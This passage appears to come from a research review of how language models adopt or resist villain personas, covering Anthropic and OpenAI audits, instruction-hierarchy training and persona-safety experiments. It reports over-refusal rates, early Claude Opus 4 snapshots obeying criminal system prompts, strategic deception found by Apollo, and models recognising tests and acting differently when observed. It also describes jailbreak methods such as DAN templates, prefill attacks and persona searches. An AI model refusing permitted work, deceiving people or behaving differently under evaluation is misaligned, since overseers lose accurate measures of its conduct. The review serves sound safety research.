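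An audit like this can follow up on a refusal, which a fixed list of questions can't do. It also tests system prompts, tools and long conversations together, and the failures of the early Opus 4 snapshots depended on at least the system prompts. The average scores are harder to use, because Anthropic says that absolute scores depend on its largely arbitrary choice of instructions, although comparisons between models should still be informative.

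An average could hide a serious weakness. Suppose 20 of the 414 conversations involve a villainous role. One model refuses the role every time and scores 1 for dangerous behaviour, while another accepts it every time and scores 10. If the two behave identically everywhere else, their averages differ by 20 × 9 ÷ 414, or about 0.43 points. With 20 such conversations among 2,300, the difference would be 0.08. It therefore helps that Anthropic also reported how many conversations scored above 5 on each quality.

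None of the ten qualities measures whether a model adopts a persona when told to. The score for departing from the helpful chatbot comes closest, but a model that convincingly plays a pirate while explaining the tides accurately is still helpful, harmless and honest. A model could therefore get an excellent score whether it plays harmless characters well or never plays them.

### Audit results from 2026

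The 2026 results show that a model's overall audit score and its willingness to help with harmful requests can change in different directions. In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on the audit, meaning that its conduct best matched the company's intentions. Two more models followed in September, described in the card for Mythos 5.1 and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

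| Model | Overall audit result | Harmful requests in these and other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Best so far at its release | Continued to refuse to run covert influence campaigns |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Best so far at its release | As an agent without production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested |

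Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) highlights the audit result, which came from thousands of simulated scenarios, and adds that the model is much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse. The low refusal rate comes from separate tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent. In those tests, Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate and borderline security work at the highest rate, so it seems to refuse fewer security requests of all kinds, harmful or not. An overall audit score combines many kinds of conduct, so a model could easily improve on most of them while becoming more willing to help someone who intends harm.

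The tests of malicious requests are therefore more relevant to villain personas than the headline is. They are still an imperfect guide, because malicious requests don't always include a character, and the early Opus 4 snapshots behaved very differently with and without one.

System prompts can also make a model safer. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single questions and longer conversations. A business that builds on the same model with a different system prompt may therefore see different behavior. This is another reason to be careful with tests of finished products, such as Modi's comparison of six chatbots.

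The card for Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, again includes the audit. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the company that the risk from misalignment remains low. He also complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but then makes its final risk judgements by feel, though he thinks this mostly leads to good decisions.

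### When a model recognises a test

All of these scores rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A system prompt that sets up a cartoonishly criminal business is an obvious clue that nobody will really get hurt, and a model that notices may refuse for that reason.

Anthropic ran a classifier over the audit conversations to find remarks by the models about being in a test or a fictional scenario. It found possible examples in 5 of 414 conversations for Opus 4, 3 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 7 for Sonnet 3.7 and 18 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4's remarks nearly always came many turns into a conversation, after the auditor had seen how the model behaved, and often after the auditor had made an obvious mistake.

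Sonnet 4 had the most such remarks, and it also scored substantially better than Anthropic's other recent models on the main measures of alignment. The remarks can't account for much of that difference, since they appeared in only about 4% of its conversations, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, an article by the software company remio about the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found internal evidence of such awareness in about 29% of conversations from its main behavioural tests, including cases where the model wrote nothing about it. That figure comes from measurements inside the model, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 counts of remarks.

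How much this matters depends on where the awareness occurs. Take the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, and the tests find harmful compliance at a rate $h$, the real rate is

$$\frac{h}{1-a}$$

With $a$ at 29% and $h$ at 1%, the real rate is 1.4%, which would hardly change anyone's view of the model. But the average may hide large differences between kinds of test. If the model recognises 90% of the villain scenarios as tests, a measured rate of 1% for those scenarios becomes a real rate of 10%. Opus 4 made its remarks mostly in the most outlandish episodes, so villain personas are probably among the tests where the measured rate is furthest below the real one.

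Recognizing a scenario as fiction could also make a model behave worse, because it might play a criminal more freely if it thinks the victims are imaginary. The early Opus 4 snapshots might have behaved a little better if the markets and customers had been real. A high rate of harmful compliance is still alarming, but a model's score, good or bad, is not a direct measure of how it behaves in ordinary use.

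Testers can reduce the problem by basing tests on real work. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra model through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and found about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Everyday tasks should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented criminal enterprise would. But people rarely ask a coding agent to play a villain, so this method produces little evidence about harmful personas.

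Both companies acknowledge the difficulty. OpenAI warns in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the alignment results can establish, and that its behaviour is harder to monitor than Sol's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that they may have misaligned behaviour that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find, or more harmful, than the company expects. A persona that the audit never tried would be one such context.

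### Checks from outside the company

Anthropic runs most of these tests itself. It chooses the scenarios, trains the auditor and decides what to publish, so even an honest audit can miss what the company overlooks. Outsiders can review the system cards it publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Norway's Simula research centre, compares the transparency and verifiability of that card with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. The review did not set out to test the models, which requires access to them.

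Outside testers could usefully examine longer conversations, because the cards show that results from single questions don't predict them very well. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, yet performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Opus 5.5's single-turn results were slightly worse than Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. Over several turns, Anthropic found that it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, a decline that the single-turn score didn't indicate.

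Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that an early snapshot of Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model its testers had studied. They advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally. Most of their scenarios used system prompts with instructions to pursue some goal no matter what, and none used a typical prompt for a helpful and honest assistant.

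Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It believes the snapshot's deference to harmful system prompts explains most, but not all, of what Apollo found. If so, much of the apparent scheming came from the model too readily adopting whatever persona the system prompt described. Some of Apollo's scenarios had artificial details, such as a business called "SocialMedia Co.", so the comparison with other models is more reliable than the absolute rates.

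The outside evidence covers only the model before the repair. When Anthropic published the card, it had no Apollo test results for the final Opus 4. It relied mainly on its own audit to conclude that the finished model would behave about as well as other models already in use.

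## Training experiments on resistance to persona instructions

Researchers can isolate causes by training copies of one model in different ways and giving every copy the same tests. Anthropic's repair of Claude Opus 4 combined several changes, which makes their separate effects harder to identify. Some researchers have used this method to teach models which sources of instructions to trust, and others have trained models on personas directly. A model trained to withstand certain personas may only have learned to recognise them, so the results are better evidence of general resistance when the test personas differ in kind from the training ones.

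### Ranking the sources of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the output of tools such as search engines. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow lower-ranked requests that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted. Mu, Lu and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) that Wallace and colleagues gave little information about their data and models.

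Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a formula. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the replies that would satisfy the source ranked $i$th. Working down from the most trusted source,

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply belongs to both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a bank's developer tells a model never to reveal account numbers and a user asks it to talk like a pirate, the model can follow both instructions, so it adopts the persona. If the developer has also told it to use plain, formal English, it can't satisfy both the developer and the user, so it ignores the persona. A model that follows this rule perfectly therefore ignores a user's persona only when a more trusted source has ruled it out.

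If a user asks a model to talk like a pirate and reveal an account number in the same message, the formula, taken literally, discards both requests. Guo and colleagues' description in words is more sensible because it discards only the conflicting instruction, so the model would talk like a pirate but keep the account number secret.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) describes three pitfalls in training a model to prioritize trusted instructions. The model may break a trusted instruction because it was too complicated to follow, not because the model prioritized a less trusted one. A language model that judges the replies may reward the wrong ones. The model in training may also learn to earn a high reward by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

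IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks designed to avoid these problems. A typical task works as follows:

1. A trusted source sets a simple constraint, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN.
2. A lower-ranked message urges the model to break the constraint. A second language model writes this message during training, tries it on the current version of the model, and revises it if it fails.
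3. A short script checks whether the reply kept the constraint, and the model earns a reward if it did.

The second model keeps testing its messages against the latest version of the model being trained, so the messages become harder to resist as that model improves. Guo and colleagues also included decoys, which are harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the trusted source gives the model a password and adds that it isn't confidential, so the model fails if it refuses to reveal it.

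They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on these tasks. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the tests closely resembled the training tasks, so the other results are more informative (higher is better throughout):

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
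| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding over-refusal, tasks like the training ones | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding over-refusal, tasks from a password-guarding game | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The perfect score on over-refusal came from tasks similar to the decoys. Results on the password game barely changed, so the training seems to have avoided the increase in over-refusal that safety training usually causes, without making the model less prone to over-refusal in general. The preference score, which measures the style of the answers, fell slightly. Guo and colleagues don't report whether the model still took on harmless characters as readily as before.

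When Guo and colleagues left out the decoys, the model's average robustness score was slightly higher, at 95.7%, and so was its safety score. But its average score for avoiding over-refusal was 0.83 instead of 0.95, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests was 0.61 instead of 0.77. A test that used only villain prompts would probably favor the version without decoys, even though it refuses too much.

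### A general skill or familiar attacks

None of the constraints in IH-Challenge involves playing a character, and the training excluded typical harmful requests because a script can't grade them reliably. Yet the trained model also became safer on difficult conversations chosen to represent real ChatGPT use. With a safety policy in the system prompt, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it remained about as helpful. Its score also improved from 0.88 to 0.95 on a test by Mu and colleagues in which examples of role-play and translation distract a model from its system prompt.

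The model probably learned to check whether an instruction conflicts with one from a more trusted source. Merely memorising ways of asking for a PIN would not have helped it handle requests about harassment. This result is the best evidence so far that training can produce a fairly general skill.

But the skill may not cover the whole ranking. The model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, even though it still failed 14% of them. Perhaps the training tasks contained few such conflicts, or perhaps the model learned the simpler rule of distrusting users and tools. This gap is important for personas because, in OpenAI's scheme, a business writes its chatbot's persona in a developer message. A business that asks for a swindler therefore creates the kind of conflict that the model didn't learn to handle better.

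People could also still get past the training with enough effort. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to try, with a bounty for each success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and on 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task. A second check by the same model lowered the latter rate to 7.1%. But when the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, its success rate kept rising. This is roughly what we would expect from the mixture account of characters.

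*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, from October 2026, uses an even simpler method. It pairs two text-processing instructions that short programs can carry out, then runs both programs to produce the right and wrong replies. This training doesn't involve characters either, so any later resistance to a user's persona instructions would have to come from a general tendency to follow higher-ranked instructions.

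### When the most trusted source asks for a villain

Ranking the sources of instructions gives no protection when the harmful persona comes from the highest-ranked source. If the system message assigns the persona of a swindler, $B_1$ contains only a swindler's replies, and under the hierarchy the model should ignore a user who asks for honest advice. Training on the hierarchy could make this worse, because it rewards the model for obeying the system message under pressure. The early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 refused harmful requests from users but carried out criminal system prompts, so they might have done fairly well on a test of the hierarchy.

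Under OpenAI's Model Spec, fixed rules take priority over every message, including a system prompt that sets a harmful persona. Guo and colleagues measured a drop in unsafe behaviour, but for a model with a safety policy in its system prompt. They don't report what happened when a harmful persona replaced the policy.

Mu and colleagues' training data show that obeying system prompts and adopting personas can be closely connected. They collected prompts from two public libraries of custom chatbots, the GPT Store and HuggingChat, and kept 1,850 for training. In one, the model plays Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who may answer only in quacks and descriptions of what he does. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick out the testable rules in each prompt and write user messages, some that fit the rules and others that conflict with them. In one conflicting message, a user commands Carlos to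 speak English and reveal his true identity, and the right response is to keep quacking.

Mu and colleagues use "robustness" to mean obeying the system prompt, so their training should strengthen personas set by developers and weaken those set by users. The owner of a chatbot that plays a duck wants this, but the same training would be harmful if the persona were a swindler.

In one study, fine-tuning on realistic prompts improved obedience considerably but fell well short of ensuring it. The study's own test used 14 system prompts held out from the same collection as the training prompts, so they were new to the model but similar to those it had trained on. The distracting examples of role-play and translation put a less familiar kind of pressure on the model.

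Mu and colleagues also found that models can fail to follow rules even when nothing conflicts with them. They added simple if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game and triggered them with ordinary messages. As the number of rules rose to 20, the success rate of every recent model they tried fell towards zero. A model that drops part of a detailed persona may therefore be overloaded by its instructions rather than resisting them.

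*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well finished models respect the hierarchy. Six models, all now several generations old, were given 1,200 prompts with conflicting instructions about format. For example, the system message asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. When given only one such instruction, each model followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two conflicted, the share of replies that satisfied the system message ranged from 9.6% for Qwen-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini, averaged over several ways of writing the prompts. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system's constraint raised its rate to 64% on the simpler prompts.

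The two GPT models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training. The models rarely mentioned the conflict, but when the GPT models did, they almost never sided with the user. This fits the explanation, although the GPT models also differ from the others in many other ways.

In a further test with three of the models, the researchers put both instructions in one user message and attributed them to sources of different social standing: a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a blog, or a majority and a minority. The table gives the share of replies that followed the instruction from the higher-standing source, counting only replies that followed exactly one instruction.

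| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies learned in pretraining influence models more than the system and user labels do. The table only partly supports this. The researchers swapped which instruction had the higher standing, so a model unaffected by standing would score about 50%. By that measure, Qwen-7B hardly responded to the executive's standing, and its 14% in the first column reflects a strong bias toward the user's message, which also contained the task. Only the appeal to a majority raised all three models clearly above 50%.

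These tests looked at single replies to conflicting instructions about things like length and capital letters. A model that miscounts sentences could still give a safety rule the right priority, since developers train models far more heavily on safety than on sentence counts.

### Making safety independent of the persona

Other researchers have trained on personas themselves. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, aim for a model whose safety doesn't depend on its character. For any harmful request $q$ and any persona $p$, they want

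$$\pi(\text{safe reply}\mid p,q)\approx\pi(\text{safe reply}\mid q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. The voice may change with the persona, but the decision to refuse should not.

Their method, which they released in May 2026, alternates between attack and defence. An automated search looks for personas that make the current model comply with harmful requests, and then training teaches the model to resist them. The training combines three goals. One is to prefer a safe answer to the harmful answer that a persona brought out, and another is to keep answering ordinary instructions properly. The last is consistency, which Li and colleagues measure by

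$$L=\mathbb{E}_{p,q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid p,q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The formula compares the model's answer to a request under a persona with its answer to the same request without one. Training treats the no-persona answer as fixed, so only the persona answer changes.

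Li and colleagues motivate this formula with a proof that the persona's influence on the answer can't exceed an average divergence of this kind. However, they reversed the order of the proof's two distributions in training to keep the model from falling back on a single stock answer, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the formula.

The formula also compares whole answers, although the stated aim concerns only their safety. If the default assistant refuses in plain prose, a refusal in pirate dialect counts as a divergence, and training will push the model towards plain prose. The trained model might therefore drop its character whenever it refuses. Li and colleagues found that role-play hardly suffered on a benign benchmark, where the score for staying in character fell from 2.83 to 2.82 for their Qwen model and from 2.69 to 2.63 for their Llama model, but that benchmark doesn't show how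 a character sounds while refusing.

The next table gives each model's rates of harmful compliance and false refusal. The harmful compliance rate is averaged over seven sets of requests, each combined with personas not used in training. The false refusal rate is averaged over five sets of harmless requests without personas.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B, false refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B, false refusal |
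|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Preference training alone | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

The full method had the lowest harmful compliance for both models. For Qwen, it also caused far fewer false refusals than supervised fine-tuning, but for Llama it caused the most false refusals of any method in the table. Li and colleagues rewrote a third of the ordinary training answers in the voices of random personas to keep the models from treating every persona as a sign of harm. They give no separate figure for harmless requests made under a persona, where that precaution should help most.

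The consistency formula contributed less than its prominence suggests. Without it, the same combination of preference training and ordinary instructions already lowered harmful compliance to 9.9% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on examples of right and wrong answers.

The test personas were new but similar to the training personas. Both sets were short descriptions that a search had refined until they produced harmful answers, although the test personas started from different personality descriptions and came from an older search method. The experiment doesn't cover personas such as a villain from a novel or a callous landlord invented by a user, which might work differently.

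One set of requests came from a collection of DAN and other prompts that people had shared online. The trained Llama gave harmful answers to 13.3% of these under the test personas, the same rate as the original Llama with no added persona. The match may be a coincidence, but it illustrates a limit of training for consistency. If a model already gives some harmful answers as the default assistant, training its other personas to give the same answers won't remove them.

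### Training a safe character into the model

Pang, Hao and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026). They show the model very few attacks and try to give it a firm character of its own. Qwen3-Max, a larger language model, invented a kind, honest and polite person who is competent at almost everything. It then answered about 600 questionnaire items on personality and values as that person would.

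Questionnaires make rather monotonous training data, so Pang and colleagues also had Qwen3-Max turn the items into everyday situations. It turned an item about making friends easily into a question about going to a gathering at a new neighbour's home. They added refusals, written in the character's voice, to 240 harmful questions, and fine-tuned small models on the result. The training examples don't include the character's description, so a model has to learn the character from the answers.

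The baseline is better matched than most. It used almost exactly the same amount of text and the same 240 harmful questions, but paired the questions with generic refusals and replaced the character's answers with ordinary conversations. In the table, "standard" is this baseline and "character" is the new method. Both prefill columns show harmful compliance when the reply began with a cheerful agreement to help.

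| Model | Harmful compliance, standard | Harmful compliance, character | With prefill, standard | With prefill, character | Harmless requests fully answered, standard | Harmless requests fully answered, character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 7.7% | 1.8% | 65.1% | 23.3% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
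| LRC-4B | 22.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 28.6% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

The character did well on the first four models, which are base models without the usual instruction tuning. When the opening of the response was prefilled, the models with a character recovered more often than the baseline models, which had apparently learned to refuse in the opening and had little ability to do so later. The models with a character were also less prone to over-refusal, although even the best of the six answered only two thirds of the harmless requests in full.

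The last two models already had an assistant character from instruction tuning, and their results were mixed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became considerably more vulnerable to prefills than it was under the baseline. Pang and colleagues suggest that the new character has to displace the existing one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers to a personality questionnaire fit this explanation. The uncertainty in its answers rose from 0.20 to 0.91, so the training left it with a less settled character than before. This is a serious limitation because most people use instruction-tuned models.

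Adding the everyday situations made the models more helpful but often less safe. Without them, the trained Gemma2-2B gave harmful answers to only 0.7% of requests but fully answered fewer than 10% of harmless ones. Adding them raised LRC-4B's harmful compliance from 2.6% to 18.8%. The extra text diluted the refusals, and the character's values alone were evidently not enough to replace them.

Pang and colleagues also put the character's description in LRC-4B's system prompt without training the model. Harmful compliance fell only from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% after training, which they take as evidence that a trained character is more robust than a prompted one. But the training also included 240 refusals, and harmful compliance was 22.2% in the baseline with generic refusals, so refusals could account for most of the difference between training and prompting.

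The test prompts here did differ in kind from the training data. Training covered one benign character and refusals of plain harmful questions, while the test used DAN-style templates. On the English templates, the rate of harmful answers fell from 30.1% with the baseline to 13.7% with the character for Llama3.1-8B, and from 3.9% to 1.5% for Gemma2-2B. Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse. For at least some models, then, a benign character protects against villains that were not in the training data.

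Pang and colleagues didn't test harmless personas, so it is less clear what kind of protection the training gives. A model trained to have a single character that is kind and honest might keep that character's values while playing a pirate, or it might be unable to play a pirate at all, and in either case it would score well on every test in the study.

### Training that weakens resistance

Training a character into a model can also make it less safe. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each on dialogue for a different character. One copy used the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to justify harmful actions. Across the copies, the average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, and the average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

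The character made a large difference. After fine-tuning as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in a series of horror films, the model refused 23.5% of harmful requests. It refused 44.7% as Gaston, the boastful villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and 88.9% as Stephen Hawking. Fine-tuning on any new data can erode safety training, so the average drop in refusals doesn't prove that role-play was the cause. The gap between Krueger and Hawking is much better evidence that role-play has an effect, since both copies of the model went through the same kind of role-play training.

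Zhao and colleagues also found a way to limit the damage. They compared how strongly the model favoured each training example when its prompt contained only the character's description and when the prompt also told it to be unsafe. If the model favoured an example more with the unsafe prompt, they kept it close to its original behaviour on that example. Villains' dialogue contained more such examples, so the method restricted training more for villains.

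| Model | Refusals before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After the safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

These are averages over ten characters and three sets of harmful requests. The safer version recovered about two thirds of the lost refusals for LLaMA and role-played about as well as the ordinary version. This suggests that much of the loss of safety can be avoided without making the role-play worse. However, the role-play score measures how much wording a reply shares with a reference answer, so a villain's reply could score well even if he no longer sounds menacing.

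Some of the models looked safer after role-play training. Qwen's average refusal rate under five jailbreak techniques rose slightly, from 45.6% to 47.3%, and Gemma's rose from 30.4% to 35.9%. Two of the techniques hide the request in a cipher or in computer code, and Zhao and colleagues think the models looked safer because they had become worse at decoding it. GPT-3.5 Turbo also looked safe when Wei and colleagues gave it encoded requests, because it had trouble decoding them.

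In this experiment, each copy of the model answered new harmful requests as the same character it was trained on. The results show what happens when a developer trains a character into a model, but they don't show whether the Hawking copy would resist a prompt to become Krueger.

Training can change how a model responds to instructions to play a villain, even when the training data contain no characters. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity using six training objectives. An objective is the quantity that training tries to improve, such as the probability of producing the sample answers in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then tested the models with five jailbreak prompts, including DAN and a one-line instruction to play an unrestricted assistant.

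Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the training objectives hardly differed after little training, but that with more training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training made models the most vulnerable. ORPO, which combines learning from good answers with making bad ones less likely, was the safest at that stage. Inoculation prompting also did well. It adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it. After the longest training on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of them and gave harmful answers to 9.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 60.0% and 8.7% for ORPO.

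Averaged over all amounts of training, ORPO had the lowest rate of harmful answers for the mathematics data, at 6.8%, followed by supervised fine-tuning at 8.5% and inoculation at 10.1%. For the other subjects, the differences were mostly within the margins of error. The case against supervised fine-tuning therefore depends on the longest training runs. ORPO also had an advantage over supervised fine-tuning because its training pairs included unsafe answers as examples to avoid. Preference training used such pairs too and did worse, so the extra data can't be the whole explanation.

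Vennemeyer and colleagues also asked the models questions that measure narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, without assigning a persona. After long training on mathematics, models trained by supervised fine-tuning, preference training or inoculation prompting gave more answers typical of these traits. Models trained with ORPO, or with a penalty for departing from the original model, showed almost no change. Inoculation reduced vulnerability to jailbreaks but did little to reduce the drift in the default character, so a developer who checks only one of the two could miss a change in the other.

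Unusually, the personas in these tests had nothing in common with the fine-tuning data, but they were also very well known. DAN had been circulating for about three years, and the models' original safety training may well have covered it. If so, a higher success rate for DAN might mean only that long training on mathematics had weakened a memorised refusal, and a villain persona the developers had never seen might have succeeded just as often before the fine-tuning as after it.

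## How far resistance holds when the prompt, language or conversation changes

A test of resistance should use a new villain rather than a famous one like DAN, and should change one thing at a time, such as the wording or the language. The result of each change can then be evidence against some explanations for why the model ignored the persona.

### Building the test

Suppose a model stays civil when a user tells it to be a callous landlord. A tester could follow up with these changes:

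| Change | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| An easygoing landlord, described at the same length | The model adopts the character | It reads personas poorly, its defaults outweigh them all, or it ranks users low |
| An odd but harmless landlord who quotes rents in turnips | The model adopts the character | It sets aside anything unusual |
| The callous landlord in new words | Harmful compliance stays low | It recognises particular phrases |
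| The callous landlord in the system prompt | Nothing changes | It ranks users low |
| The callous landlord in another language | Harmful compliance rises | It keeps its values in every role |
| A longer conversation | The voice lasts, but harmful compliance rises | It keeps its values in every role |
| The callous landlord in the middle of routine paperwork | Harmful compliance stays low | It suspects a test |
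| New attempts that the tester adapts after each refusal | Harmful compliance stays low | It recognises a malicious type |

The tester should score whether the model adopts the persona separately from whether it complies with harmful requests, and repeat each version with no persona. The tester should also apply every change to the harmless landlords, because a new position or language can affect a model's answers to any prompt. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested by showing it only its character description and the conversation, not the kind of harm being tested.

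The turnip landlord serves as a harmless control, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests just because the setting is unusual. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with and without a sentence about a supreme court in front of them. In German, the added sentence raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for requests on sexual topics from 6% to 59%, although a court has obvious reasons to discuss such topics. Qwen 3 refused almost nothing either way. If Llama also refused to play a villain, it would be hard to tell whether it was objecting to the character or just reacting to the unusual setting.

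### Adopting the name and adopting the values

A change of wording can affect how fully a model takes on a character and how badly the character behaves, and one can change much more than the other. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called Personascope to measure them separately. A language model judges the answers, and the results produce two scores from 0 to 1:

- **Persona-Adoption Depth (PAD)** is how fully the model identifies as the character. It is high if the model gives the character's name, denies being an AI, and stays in character when asked to step out of it.
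- **Value Drift (VD)** is how far the persona moves the model's conduct towards harm. Five of its six parts cover refusals and answers to questions about values. The sixth is whether the character claims knowledge it couldn't have, such as a wizard's expertise in programming.

They gave GPT-4.1 several system prompts that made it Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books:

| System prompt | PAD | VD |
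|---|---|---|
| Full instruction to use his voice and answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Three rewordings of the full instruction | 0.91–0.96 | 0.56–0.66 |
| His name alone | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When GPT-4.1 is asked to play Voldemort, the full instruction produces more than three times as much Value Drift as the name alone. A tester who used only the name might therefore conclude that the model mostly keeps its own values, and greatly overestimate how secure they are.

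With a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a PAD of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity and usually answered them as the assistant. It also adopted the character only shallowly when that character was Marie Curie, the harmless control, so a habit of refusing to play villains can't fully explain its low PAD.

PAD lowers a model's score when it admits to being an AI, so a model that follows Anthropic's constitution could play Curie well and still score poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5's moral judgements also varied between personas about as much as a typical model's in the 15-model benchmark, so it does respond to personas in some ways.

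None of the combinations that Berczi and colleagues tried had low PAD and high VD, meaning that no persona made a model behave much worse without the model also identifying as the character. This is some evidence that models take on a persona before it makes them behave worse, but the study covered few models and personas, and most of the scores are based on eight answers per question.

The wording of the tester's questions also matters. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, one measure of how Voldemort justified himself fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and another, for a fine-tuned version of the character, fell from 0.80 to zero.

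### Position in the prompt

Researchers move a persona from the user's message to the system prompt to test whether a model gives the user low priority, but the move can have other effects. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the same harmless writing rules in each place, with no competing instructions. Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of the rules when they were in the user's message, while Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. A similar change in how often a model adopts a villain persona would therefore be weak evidence of how much it trusts the user.

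The order of instructions also affects which one a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports on nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models that received conflicting instructions. When both instructions were in one message, every model usually followed the first. When they were in separate messages, Qwen models often followed the later one. A model might therefore ignore a villain persona at the end of a message but adopt it at the beginning, so the tester should try the matched harmless persona in both positions and compare the results.

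A model can also stop speaking as a persona during use. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents whose persona is no longer in the system prompt but remains in the conversation. The model can still represent the character, but it reverts to speaking as its default identity. A tester who saw only the later replies might mistake this for resistance.

### Other languages

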